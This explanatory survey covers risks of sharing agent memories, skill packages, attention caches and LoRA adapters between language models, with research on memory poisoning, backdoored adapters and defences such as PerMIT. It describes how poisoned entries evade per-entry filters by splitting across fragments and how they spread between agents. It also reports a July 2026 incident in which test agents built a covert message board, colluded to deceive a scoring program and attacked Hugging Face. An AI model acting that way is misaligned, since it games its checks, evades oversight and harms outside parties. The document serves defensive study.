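# Sharing memories, skills and weight patches between language models: poisoning, provenance and safe reuse

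## What a shared pool of model knowledge contains

In a community pool of model knowledge, many people, or software agents working for them, contribute pieces that others load into their own language models. A piece may be a sentence of advice that an agent saved after a failed task, a folder of instructions for filling in a tax form, or a file of numbers that makes a model better at programming. Sharing saves others from working out the same thing again, but it also makes a model's behaviour depend on strangers. How safe this is depends largely on the kind of piece and how it enters the model.

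### Weights, prompt and context

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes how probable each possible next token is. The result depends on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers that are set in training and stay the same from run to run. Alibaba's Qwen group reports that its open model Qwen3-8B has 8.2 billion of them. The context is everything the model processes in one run, including the prompt (the text that a user or program supplies for that run), earlier conversation, fetched documents and the output of tools. Each new task starts with a fresh context. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools such as a browser or a command line, so that its output can cause actions.

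The base model is the language model, with its original weights, that someone loads a shared piece into. Memories and skill packages are added to its context. Stored attention caches let it skip part of the computation needed to process a context, and weight patches change its weights.

### Memories, skills and caches

Memories are the simplest items in a shared pool. An agent finishes a task and saves an entry, usually as text. When a later task looks similar, a retrieval program searches the store and copies the matching entries into the prompt. Most systems save only what seemed useful for the task at hand. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI*, Yamanaka, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) favour keeping the whole record and extracting from it on demand, because a detail that was useless in one task may matter in another. They prefer text to weights for this because retraining after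 every experience costs too much and knowledge held in weights can be inflexible. For example, a model trained on the statement that Plato taught Aristotle may fail when a user asks who Aristotle's teacher was.

The same paper represents the pooled store of K agents as a union, S = M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ … ∪ M_K, where M_i is the set of experiences that agent i has collected. A union doesn't record which agent supplied each entry, so anyone who needs that information must store it separately.

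A skill package is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a class of tasks. People install these packages from a registry, a public site that lists them. Nous Research's *Peft Fine Tuning*, written for its Hermes agent, has code for switching between weight patches, merging one into a model and uploading the merged model. Much the same code appears in *peft fine tuning* on skills.cat, a public listing site.

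Attention caches, also called key-value or KV caches, store intermediate results from processing a text. For every token, each layer of the model computes a key and a value, two short lists of numbers used to process later tokens. Serving software can save these lists and reuse them instead of recomputing them when the same text appears again. The standard method, prefix caching, requires the same model and exactly the same text from the start of the prompt, because a passage's keys and values depend on the model's weights and on everything before the passage.

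In *KVShareArena*, Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026) measured how well cached documents work when the preceding text changes. They cached documents separately, combined the caches in a new prompt and corrected only the positions. They then compared the answers with those produced without the documents and those produced by processing the full text afresh. Averaged over five models, the reused caches recovered 63% of the gap between these two baselines on questions about scientific papers, but 21% on questions that need facts from several documents. For Qwen3-8B, the second figure was 3%. Caches are therefore poorly suited to sharing with strangers, who will rarely have the same model and the same preceding text.

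### Weight patches and the LoRA formula

A weight patch is a file of changes to a model's weights that adds knowledge or behaviour when loaded. Full fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training on new examples, can change every weight and leaves a file as large as the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix W:

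W′ = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is a small number such as 8. Storing B and A takes r(m + n) numbers, while storing W takes mn. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix with r = 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or 1/256 as many. But the correction can shift the matrix's output along at most r independent directions. Software usually also multiplies BA by a fixed scaling factor from the adapter's settings. A LoRA adapter consists of these pairs of small matrices, one pair for each weight matrix that the patch changes.

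The dimensions in Qwen's configuration file allow the sum for a whole model. Each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B has seven large matrices, or projections. At rank 8 the query and output projections, both 4096 by 4096, need 65,536 numbers each. The key and value projections are narrower, 4096 to 1024, and need 40,960 each. Three feed-forward projections connect 4096 with 12,288 and need 131,072 each. That makes 606,208 per layer and 21,823,488 in all, about 0.27% of the model's 8.2 billion. At 16 bits per number the adapter takes about 44 MB; the full model in Qwen's repository takes 16.4 GB. (A KV cache for the same model passes 44 MB after roughly 300 tokens of text.)

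An adapter's size depends on its rank and on which matrices it adapts. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a size of about 10 MB for a Llama-2-7B adapter, while *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes one company whose adapters are 2 GB each.

For an input x, the patched matrix gives W′x = Wx + B(Ax). Software can therefore leave W unchanged and compute the adapter's term, B(Ax), separately, which lets one server switch adapters between requests. Or it can add BA to W once and save the merged model, which then has no separate adapter to remove.

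The numbers in B and A mean nothing to a human reader, and different numbers can produce the same patch. Multiplying B by an invertible r-by-r matrix and A by its inverse changes the numbers in the file but not the product BA, so the model's behaviour stays the same. For this reason, *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) measures a patch by the size of BA.

A developer can also use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, to generate an adapter from a text. *Code2LoRA* (2026) does this for software repositories, and the adapters it generates are about 1.3 MB. A compiled skill is a skill package turned into a weight patch, so its text no longer appears in the prompt.

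### How the four kinds compare

| Kind of piece | Can a person read it? | Does it work on another base model? | Can it run code? | Can anyone withdraw it after copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | Yes | Usually, since language models process text | Not by itself, though an agent with tools may act on it | No. The pool can delete the entry, but copies and later notes based on it remain |
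| Skill package | Yes, including scripts in source form | Usually, if the agent has the tools it needs | Yes, through its scripts | No. The registry can delist it, but installed copies remain |
| Attention cache | No | At best on another version of the same model, with possible loss of quality | The stored numbers cannot | No, but a copy loses much of its use when the model or preceding text changes |
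| Weight patch | No | Not reliably; its maker trains it for one version of one model | The stored numbers cannot, but code in the same repository can | No. The hub can delete the file, but downloads and merged models remain |

The entry on code in the last row matters because downloaded repositories can hold more than weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists unsafe file formats and model repositories with code that runs at load time among the risks of public hubs. These are ordinary software problems, so ordinary defences such as isolated loading apply. A patch of pure numbers that changes what the model writes is harder to deal with, because its effect appears only when someone runs the model.

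### Terms for what can go wrong

Poisoning is the deliberate insertion of false or harmful content into a store or a training set. Contamination is harm from wrong, stale or misplaced content that nobody meant to cause harm. For example, an agent working on version 3 of a program might retrieve a note that is correct for version 2. Poisoned and contaminated content can look identical in the pool, but they need different remedies. Banning a contributor stops a poisoner but doesn't fix an outdated note.

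Prompt injection occurs when an AI system treats text in outside content as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and the retrieved material in one stream of tokens. For example, a shared memory might contain a command where its user expected a fact.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as a word or a topic, is present, so tests without the trigger will not reveal it. Liu and colleagues point out that users cannot directly check whether someone has tampered with an adapter's weights.

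Provenance is the record of who made a piece of content, from what, and whether it has changed since. An endorsement records a user's or agent's judgement that one exact piece of content may be used. A pool may need both, because content with complete provenance can still be useless or harmful, and an endorser can approve content of unknown origin.

### The life of one shared piece

A shared pool can contain weight patches such as *FinVector-Market-4B* (2026), a LoRA adapter for structured financial tasks. Its makers trained it for one base model, Qwen3.5-4B, and kept the training corpus, the prompts and the code used to build them private. Outsiders can run the adapter, but they cannot repeat the benchmark item by item without that material. Anyone who uses it is trusting its makers' choice of data and their account of the results.

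The file's makers published it with a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that in practice changes whenever the file does. The hash matches the one in their evaluation records, so a user can confirm that the scores belong to this exact file. The hub also has to decide what to require before it accepts an upload, and it often requires very little for adapters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes adapters as components that people download and use immediately, without institutional review.

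The user then has to choose a piece and decide which evidence to believe. *Customization under Fire* (2026) reports that people on sites for image-model adapters typically choose by preview images, titles and community ratings. A rating can show that a piece did its advertised job for other people, but it is weak evidence that the piece has no backdoor, because those people probably never used the trigger.

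Anyone who loads an adapter relies on its label to name the right base model. In the format that Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* documents, an adapter comes with a small configuration file that names its base model, and the library fetches that model and applies the adapter to it. Aharon and colleagues sampled 80 public adapters and checked whether the declared base was exactly the intended one and whether the patch was large enough to have any effect. Six passed. One adapter listed for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3, and it changed Llama 3.1's output in visible but meaningless ways. Another was so small that it did nothing. An adapter that fails is not necessarily bad, since many would work well on the version they were made for. The sample is small, but the result still gives little reason to load an adapter based on its listing alone.

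Some users combine pieces, and must then decide whether pieces that passed inspection individually are acceptable together. Combining may be uncommon. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) found that in one commercial image service, 20.7% of requests used one adapter and 1.6% used several. In a test that involved no attack, Aharon and colleagues added four adapters that had passed their checks to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at full strength. Its score fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 62.8% to 44.5% on HumanEval, a programming test. Halving the strength of each adapter restored the mathematics score almost entirely but raised the programming score only to 56.1%. Combining text can also cause problems, as Yamanaka and colleagues note that a model with two conflicting memories in its context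 may follow either or neither.

Users have to reconsider earlier decisions when a shared file or its base model is updated. If the maker replaces the file, its hash changes and an endorsement of the old file does not carry over, so the user must either accept new versions automatically or stay with the one already checked. If the base model changes, an unchanged adapter can become the wrong one. Of four adapters that Aharon and colleagues considered for version 0.3 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, two were listed as adapters for version 0.1 or 0.2.

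Withdrawal comes last, when a maker or a hub learns that a piece is faulty and takes it down. Users have to trust that someone will tell them, and they have to know what they loaded, which they can easily be unaware of. For example, the commands in Nous Research's skill package merge an adapter into its base model and upload the result as a new model. If the adapter is later withdrawn, a person who downloads the merged model may have no sign that it contains the adapter.

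### What exists today

Adapter hubs are in wide use. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) reported in February that Hugging Face, which runs the main public hub for open models, hosted hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) gave a figure of the same order of magnitude in May. Nearly all adapters for language models are LoRA adapters. Hugging Face's *Beyond LoRA* (2026) found LoRA in 98.4% of a sample of 20,834 model descriptions that mention exactly one adapter technique. vLLM, a widely used serving program, loads only LoRA adapters.

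Larger published totals cover more than adapters for language models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's mid-year report, gives 2.96 million public model repositories of every sort. Constellation Research cites the same report for 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models, growing by 180 to 210 a day, but derivatives include compressed copies and full fine-tunes. Adapters for image models are also shared on a large scale. *Customization under Fire* repeats a figure of 868,069 adapters trained each month on Civitai, an image-model site. That figure comes from a case study by Runpod, a cloud company, and is best treated as a vendor's claim.

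One user can draw on far fewer pieces than the totals suggest. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs* started with the public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, the base model with the most, and had 958 left after filtering for licence, file format, type of task and obvious defects. Most pieces also have few users who can vouch for them. According to The AI Wire's summary, 85.6% of all models on the hub have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

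Skill packages also have public registries. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* lists agent skills among the routes for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches users through a component they install. Attention caches mostly stay inside the systems that made them; Shi and colleagues name the serving programs vLLM and SGLang, along with commercial model services, as users of prefix caching. Shared agent memory is the least developed of the four. A few systems exist, such as MemOS, which lets institutions publish knowledge modules and subscribe to each other's. But Yamanaka and colleagues still describe sharing experience between agents as largely unexplored, and their own evidence for such sharing comes from simple experiments.

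## How false or harmful entries get into shared memory

Few agents share memory yet, so researchers have measured poisoning mostly in agents that keep a private store. Their results still apply in part to shared memory, because a false entry must pass through the same three stages in both: an agent writes it to memory, a retrieval program selects it for a later task, and a model uses it.

### Writing, retrieval and use

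Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe memory as a loop of sessions, each of which is one task. The trajectory of session t, written τ_t, contains the user's request, the agent's actions, the results from its tools and the final answer. When the session ends, the memory system updates its store M:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

U stands for whatever the system does when it writes, such as copying, summarizing, extracting facts or merging entries. Each session begins with a search, ρ, of the store that the previous session left, and the system adds the results to the user's request x_t:

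c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Tool results are part of the trajectory, so text from a stranger's web page reaches U along with the user's own words. A private store serves only one user's sessions, but in a community pool, an entry from one person's session can appear in another person's.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four occasions on which an agent writes to memory: when some text contains an instruction to remember something, when the agent judges that something is worth keeping, when it condenses a long history to save space, and when it turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. Only the first requires anything that looks like a command.

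*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a software documentation page that falsely names an attacker's server as the official download site for a package. The paper's example involves a single user, but the same page could also affect a community pool. One user's agent might read the page while looking up how to install the package. At the end of the session, the memory system condenses what the agent read into a short installation note and saves it in the pool, whether or not the user has used the server. The note gives the server's address but may leave out the page it came from. Some weeks later, another user, who never saw the page, asks an agent to install the same package. The retrieval program finds the note because it resembles the request, and the model recommends the server.

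The false entry could have failed at any stage. The memory writer might have dropped the address, the search might have ranked other notes higher, or the model might not have used the note. Zang and colleagues measured the loss at the writing stage by running four published attacks against four memory systems. Retrieval succeeded 93.1% of the time when they put the original text straight into the store, but only 77.9% of the time after the memory writer had processed it, because rewriting can remove the wording that a search depends on.

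Rewriting an entry can also remove the signs of where it came from. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory laundering" for stored context that a model summarizes and later reuses. In the example, once the note no longer includes the page's address, nobody can tell the note from advice that the first user had checked.

### From direct access to ordinary documents

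This line of research began with AgentPoison in 2024 and MINJA in 2025. In AgentPoison, the attacker can place entries directly in an agent's memory or knowledge base. In MINJA, the attacker can only talk to the agent, which saves the harmful result of the conversation in its memory.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, call these assumptions impractical because an attacker would need access to somebody's memory store or account. That objection is fair for a personal assistant, but the assumptions describe normal operation in a community pool, where anyone who joins can contribute entries that others will read. Zang and colleagues likewise observe that MINJA works only if the attacker's messages enter a store that the victim later uses, such as memory shared between users.

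Torres and colleagues studied attackers who can only send the user emails and calendar invitations. They tested 16 scenarios on five agent designs, each with four language models, after filling the agents' memories with a simulated working week. The false or harmful content reached memory about 98% of the time. On average, a later, ordinary request activated it about 60% of the time.

ExpeL, which stores past sequences of actions, had the lowest activation rates, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues attribute this to ExpeL presenting memories as examples to learn from instead of established facts. But ExpeL did worst when they tried a standard prompt injection, which worked on it 92% of the time.

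### How often poisoning works

The benchmark that Dash and colleagues built, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's Hermes, with the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B. The cases cover six classes of attack:

- an open instruction to remember something
- an instruction that takes effect after a likely reply from the user
- repetition that makes a claim seem important when the agent condenses its history
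- a false fact in the style of ordinary documentation
- an invented record of a past success
- a harmful step in a task that the agent then saves as a procedure

The attack success rate, defined as the share of cases in which the harmful instruction or a paraphrase of it ended up in memory, averaged 50.46%. Of the stored entries, 41.05% influenced the agent's behaviour in a later session.

The averages combine very different results for the two agents. Hermes stored the harmful entry in 66.67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.25%. Of the entries each agent stored, 64.70% later influenced Hermes and 17.40% later influenced OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to two design choices. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its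 memory into every new session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Both of Hermes's choices help an agent learn from experience, so a pool that adopts the safer settings will give up some of the benefit of sharing.

MemoryDojo tracks one piece of harmful text over a longer period. Yang and colleagues inserted the text into a single tool result in the first of a series of tasks, then let the agent continue ordinary work for up to 34 further sessions. They compared five open-source memory systems, all using GPT-5.6 Luna.

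| Memory system | What it stores | Harmful text reached memory | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% |
| Memora | Linked facts and records of events | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% |
| Letta | Memory in several tiers | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% |
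| Graphiti | A graph of relations between things | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

Mem0 and Graphiti produced nearly the same result for different reasons. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and it often left out the harmful instruction. Graphiti nearly always stored the text, but its search returns short statements of fact. In one run that Yang and colleagues examined, those statements omitted the instruction.

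The figures in the last column rose to between 9.3% and 46.3% when the researchers revised the harmful text to suit each memory system. The attack worked less often when the store was fuller. In a test with mixed tasks and about 50 earlier conversations already in memory, the agents did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. A large community pool might dilute false entries in the same way, though a topic with few entries would gain little protection. Diluted entries still have many chances to cause harm over time. Even with the fuller store, the attack worked in at least one later task in 45% of the runs with Memora.

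The choice of model matters too, but newer models are not always safer. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned memory changed GPT-5's response in 66.9% of cases and the older GPT-4o's in 54.7%. *AgentCanary* (2026) found poisoned memory effective against most of the models it covered, with Claude Opus 4.6 a clear exception. It also reports that agents rarely examine stored knowledge as carefully as fresh input. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that agents that resisted an attack within a single interaction could still be vulnerable when the harmful content entered in one interaction and took effect in another.

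### Why checks at the time of writing miss some harm

The obvious defence is to examine each entry before saving it. Gao and colleagues tested this defence on ten language models with 1,227 cases at three levels of difficulty. At level 1, a single entry is openly harmful or false. At level 2, the attacker spreads the falsehood over several entries that are each plausible. For example, the attacker writes in one note that a company has two servers, in another that the newer one is faster, and in a third gives their own address as the newer server's. At level 3, an entry has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as when a model prepares a monthly report.

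The table gives the share of poisoned tests in which the model's response matched the attacker's aim, averaged over the ten models.

| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge at writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
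| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check removed about nine-tenths of the harm at level 1, but less than two-thirds at levels 2 and 3. It lowered accuracy on clean tasks only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.7%. Checking entries when they are written is therefore worthwhile, though it leaves substantial harm at levels 2 and 3.

To find out why, Gao and colleagues removed entries from what the model had retrieved and ran the task again. Let Δ_i be the change in the response when they removed entry i, and Δ_ij the change when they removed entries i and j together. They then calculated:

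Ω_ij = Δ_i + Δ_j − Δ_ij

Suppose a harmful response counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. If the harm requires both entries, removing either one prevents it, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the entries contribute independently, Ω is 0. If either entry alone is enough, removing just one doesn't prevent the harm, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. On a graded scale, the average Ω for level 2 was 0.176, which is consistent with harm that depends on a combination of entries.

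A filter that reads one entry at a time cannot detect harm that arises only when entries are combined. Checking every combination would quickly become impractical in a large pool, since 10,000 entries form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. The entries in a harmful combination may also come from different contributors, months apart. The filter could reject every entry that might form part of such a combination, but it would also reject much useful information.

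Level 2 attacks can work only if the search returns all the fragments for the same task. When entries were checked as they were written to memory, 38.6% of level 2 cases got into memory but failed because the search didn't return every fragment. When the search did return them all, 83.6% of cases caused harm.

At level 3, a check made when the agent saves an entry lacks information about the later task. Gao and colleagues found that the same entry had more influence in the situation the attacker had in mind than in ordinary ones, by 0.242 on average. Nobody can measure that difference when the entry is saved, because the later request doesn't exist yet. A second check at retrieval could at least use the request and the other retrieved entries.

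Filters also often miss single entries that look like ordinary facts. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors designed for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84.4% of the attacks with recognizable signs such as commands, but only 42.5% of those without them. Training the detectors on examples of memory poisoning, or adapting their instructions, brought little overall improvement. A false statement about a company's network has no suspicious wording, so a detector would need information about the network to catch it. In a community pool, other users may have that information, which is one argument for schemes that collect their endorsements.

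### Contamination without an attacker

Shared memory can cause harm even when every contributor is honest. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make this point in *PerMIT*, citing *No Attacker Needed* (Yang and others, 2026), a study of unintentional contamination between users of agents with shared state. This can happen because, in the loop above, U saves what was useful in one session without information about who will read it. Suppose one team's agent saves a note that sales figures exclude tax, which is correct for that team. If the retrieval program returns the note to a team that includes tax, the second team's report will be wrong, even though nobody lied or changed the note.

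That note contains nothing that a filter for malicious text should reject. It lacks a statement of where it applies, such as the team, software version or date. This omission also makes contamination hard to notice later, because the note's author will confirm to anyone who checks that it is true.

Misplaced entries can also disclose private information. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical research group that shares one agent. The agent learns one member's methods for crystallography experiments and saves them in a common playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent summarizes the playbook and reveals the member's unpublished plans.

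*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with simulated users in which a search of a pooled store returned other users' entries. Giving each user a separate store, limiting searches to the user's own entries, or checking who owns each result could each prevent this disclosure. A community pool can't rely on these remedies alone, because its purpose is to let people read entries that others wrote. It has to separate private entries from shared ones before publication.

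Some kinds of contamination last longer than others. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), misplaced preferences persisted at full strength on every model tested, and instructions persisted wherever a model had adopted them. The persistence of false facts varied because some models corrected them. Contamination rose from 40% to 75% over four successive processing stages. The paper treats this as a security problem, but a preference saved by mistake could plausibly persist in the same way. Fact-checking wouldn't help much with preferences such as "keep reports short", which are neither true nor false.

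### What sharing adds

The first change is that a poisoned entry can reach everyone who uses the pool, instead of the one user of a private store. Suppose a thousand people use a common store and each makes a request related to the same harmful entry. At the rates in MPBench, the entry would influence about 650 of the sessions if their agents worked like Hermes, and about 170 if they worked like OpenClaw. These numbers are only an illustration, since Dash and colleagues excluded stores with several users. But they show that a single successful write could influence many sessions even with the more cautious design.

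The source of an entry can also matter. Gao and colleagues found that harmful content caused more corruption when it came from another agent's message or a tool result than when it came from user input, and most of the material in a shared pool comes from other agents.

The second change is that agents may republish what they read. After an agent uses a false entry, its new trajectory can repeat the claim, and U may save the claim again in different words. Yang and colleagues found entries derived this way in all five memory systems. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the later tasks that retrieved harmful text retrieved at least one of these new or rewritten entries, with or without the original. Deleting the original would have left those entries in place. Several entries that repeat a claim can also make it look well established, even though they all come from one source.

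Copies of a harmful entry can spread even between agents that don't share a memory store. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulated workplaces in which every assistant had a private memory and people exchanged ordinary documents. Harmful content passed from a document into an assistant's memory, then into a document that assistant wrote, and then into the memory of the next assistant to read that document. In the larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, the content reached 60–80% of the assistants, through chains of up to eight steps.

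The main results relied on an attacker-controlled service that restored the harmful text at each step. Without it, the assistants had to reproduce the text from memory, and the text deteriorated as they summarized and paraphrased it. Blocking connections to unknown outside services would therefore prevent the stronger version of the attack. A community pool may partly replace that service, since it keeps an exact copy of the original entry for everyone who searches.

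### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing created their own shared store. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI was testing hacking skills and intended each agent to work alone. An error in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. Some agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other through a system for installing software, and one of them started a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that grew out of joint efforts to deceive the program that scored the test.

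The board resembled a shared memory in that posts stayed available after their authors had moved on, newcomers could build on earlier work, and one post could reach hundreds of readers. It also carried a false claim that no attacker had planted. Agents had concluded from a paper about the test that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers. The agent that started the board passed this on to a newcomer, which went on to organize much of the work. METR understands that OpenAI had not put any such check in place. Yet METR estimates that most activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack went into projects meant to get around the check.

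In other respects the board was more like a workplace chat than a community pool, which normally supplies saved entries through a search. Agents used the board to ask each other questions, assign tasks and form teams. They had similar goals before they found it, so a poisoned entry does not explain the attack. METR had to rely on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, for much of its analysis of the messages, so the finer details are uncertain. The incident is good evidence that large numbers of agents will read and act on each other's posts, but it doesn't measure how easily an outsider could mislead them.

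### Shared attention caches

A stored attention cache is harder to check than a written note, because the recipient cannot read it and compare it with other sources. The cache may come with the text that supposedly produced it, but the recipient has no simple way to confirm that it came from that text.

A cache has no standard copy to compare it with, because its contents depend on the model and the preceding text. To check one exactly, the recipient would need both and would have to process the whole passage again, losing the time that sharing was meant to save. In tests by Shi and colleagues, most methods of reusing caches cut the wait for an answer's first token about tenfold compared with processing the text afresh.

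Checking the keys and values of only a few tokens would not save much computation. In a standard language model, a token's keys and values in the first layer depend only on the token and its position, so recomputing them takes little computation. In later layers, they also depend on all the tokens before it. For Qwen3-8B, a quick check would therefore cover only the first of 36 layers.

Even a full comparison may not show whether a cache was tampered with, because legitimate processing can also change its contents. Many of the methods that Shi and colleagues tested correct a cache for a new setting or compress it to save space. Their study measured loss of quality and did not test malicious caches, so how much an attacker could achieve this way remains unknown. For most pools, it is safer to share the text and let each recipient compute the cache.

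## Deciding which shared memories to trust

Even a pool that shares only text needs a way to decide which entries an agent may use. Some proposed systems make entries exchangeable or control who can read them. Others check that a copy is intact, compare entries with each other, or collect users' endorsements.

### Formats, access rules and verified copies

In June 2026, Google Cloud announced the Open Knowledge Format, which standardizes how agents write and exchange knowledge so that one agent can load another's notes. The format does not address attacks on memory, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so an agent can load a correctly formatted false note as easily as a true one.

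They contrast this with LLM-Wiki, a set-up for coding agents that the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shared and thousands of people adopted. They attribute its success to Karpathy's reputation and to thousands of stars (a form of public approval) on the code-sharing site GitHub, neither of which an ordinary contributor to a pool has.

Collaborative Memory, which Rezazadeh and others proposed in 2025, tags each fragment of memory with its provenance and applies rules about who may read and write it. According to *AIM* (2026), the system uses a graph to link users to the agents they may use, and keeps each fragment in either a private or a shared store. *AIM* also sorts entries into private and shared automatically, and enforces the access rules in the search index. Such rules could prevent leaks like the one described earlier, of unpublished research plans, but agents have trouble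 following them. *GateMem* (2026) tests agents that several people share, with 2,218 hidden checks in 91 long episodes. The checks cover whether an agent answers permitted questions, withholds what a person may not see, and forgets what someone has asked it to delete. These three aims conflicted across a range of models and memory systems.

Rules about who may write to a shared memory store don't determine which entries should stay there. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares shared memory to a commons, a resource that a group manages together. On this view, the store also needs rules about who may turn a candidate entry into lasting shared memory, what evidence they need, and what record of disagreement to keep. The paper presents its design as a hypothesis.

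Portable Agent Memory, a protocol Ravindran proposed in 2026, transfers memories between different kinds of agent. The recipient can verify cryptographically that a copy is intact, and the protocol loads memories in a way meant to resist prompt injection. But this verification does not show that a memory is true, and Jiang and colleagues observe that the protocol does not establish what adopted content can make the recipient's agent do.

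### Comparing memories with each other

A-MemGuard, by Wei and others (2025), has a model reason about the current task from each retrieved memory separately, then compares the lines of reasoning and treats a memory as suspect if its conclusion differs from the others. This can expose an entry that a check at the time it was stored would miss, because the entry looks harmless alone but leads to an odd action in a particular situation.

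The method needs honest entries on the same subject for comparison, which a community pool may not have. A specialized topic may have only one entry. On other topics, the entries that agree may all be reworded copies of one false claim.

### How PerMIT keeps outside text from the agent

PerMIT (Jiang and others, October 2026) treats all outside content as untrusted, including web pages, tool results, files and text that the user pastes in. Only what the user types and exact values that someone has approved count as trusted.

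The protected model, which plans the work and calls tools, receives a handle in place of untrusted text. A handle is an identifier, such as h₃, that stands for the stored text without revealing it. A second model, the quarantined reader, can search the untrusted store but has no tools, so harmful text that misleads it cannot make it send or delete anything. The reader writes short programs to search the store, copies values word for word and cites the entries they came from. Ordinary software then checks that the answer has the required form and that the cited entries exist. The protected model receives the same kind of handle even if the reader finds nothing or fails, because otherwise an attacker could influence the agent by making searches fail.

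When the protected model tries to use a handle in a tool call, a confirmation gate displays the exact text behind the handle, its source, the tool and the user's original instruction. A person, a language model or both can then accept or reject. Acceptance creates a trusted copy of the text for that tool and leaves the original untrusted.

In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a user's agent searches the web for a dentist, and one of the results contains a planted instruction. The protected model receives only handles for the pages and for the summary that the reader saves. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to a sister. The reader searches the store and returns a handle, which the protected model puts in the body of the email. The user typed the sister's address, so only the handle needs approval, and the gate shows a reviewer the text it stands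 for. If the reader picked up the planted instruction, the reviewer sees it where a phone number should be. If the text is the number, the reviewer approves it and the email is sent. The agent can then email that number again without asking, but it needs new approval to use the number with a different sensitive tool (one whose calls have outside effects).

### The two integrity theorems

The first theorem, Action Integrity, limits what can reach a sensitive tool. Let T be the set of values that the user has typed, and A the set of pairs (v, t) for which the user has accepted the exact value v for tool t. Whenever the agent calls a sensitive tool t with a value v,

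v ∈ T or (v, t) ∈ A

This holds whatever the attacker writes and however the two models behave.

The second, Reasoning Integrity, covers everything else the agent does. It compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that may differ in their untrusted content. DT is the full record of what the system showed the reviewer and what the reviewer decided. Beh_P is the sequence of the protected model's operations, tool calls and replies.

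DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh_P(ρ₁) = Beh_P(ρ₂)

If the displays and decisions were the same in both runs, the agent behaved the same way in both. Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only through something in the record.

The theorems depend on these assumptions:

- The software labels every stored item by its source.
- Stored items never change.
- The gate displays exactly what the tool will receive.
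- For Action Integrity, an acceptance means that the user intends that exact value for that tool.
- For Reasoning Integrity, both runs start from the same protected state and have the same typed input, random choices, schedule and length.

The software must also follow PerMIT's rules. Timing and compromised software are outside the guarantees.

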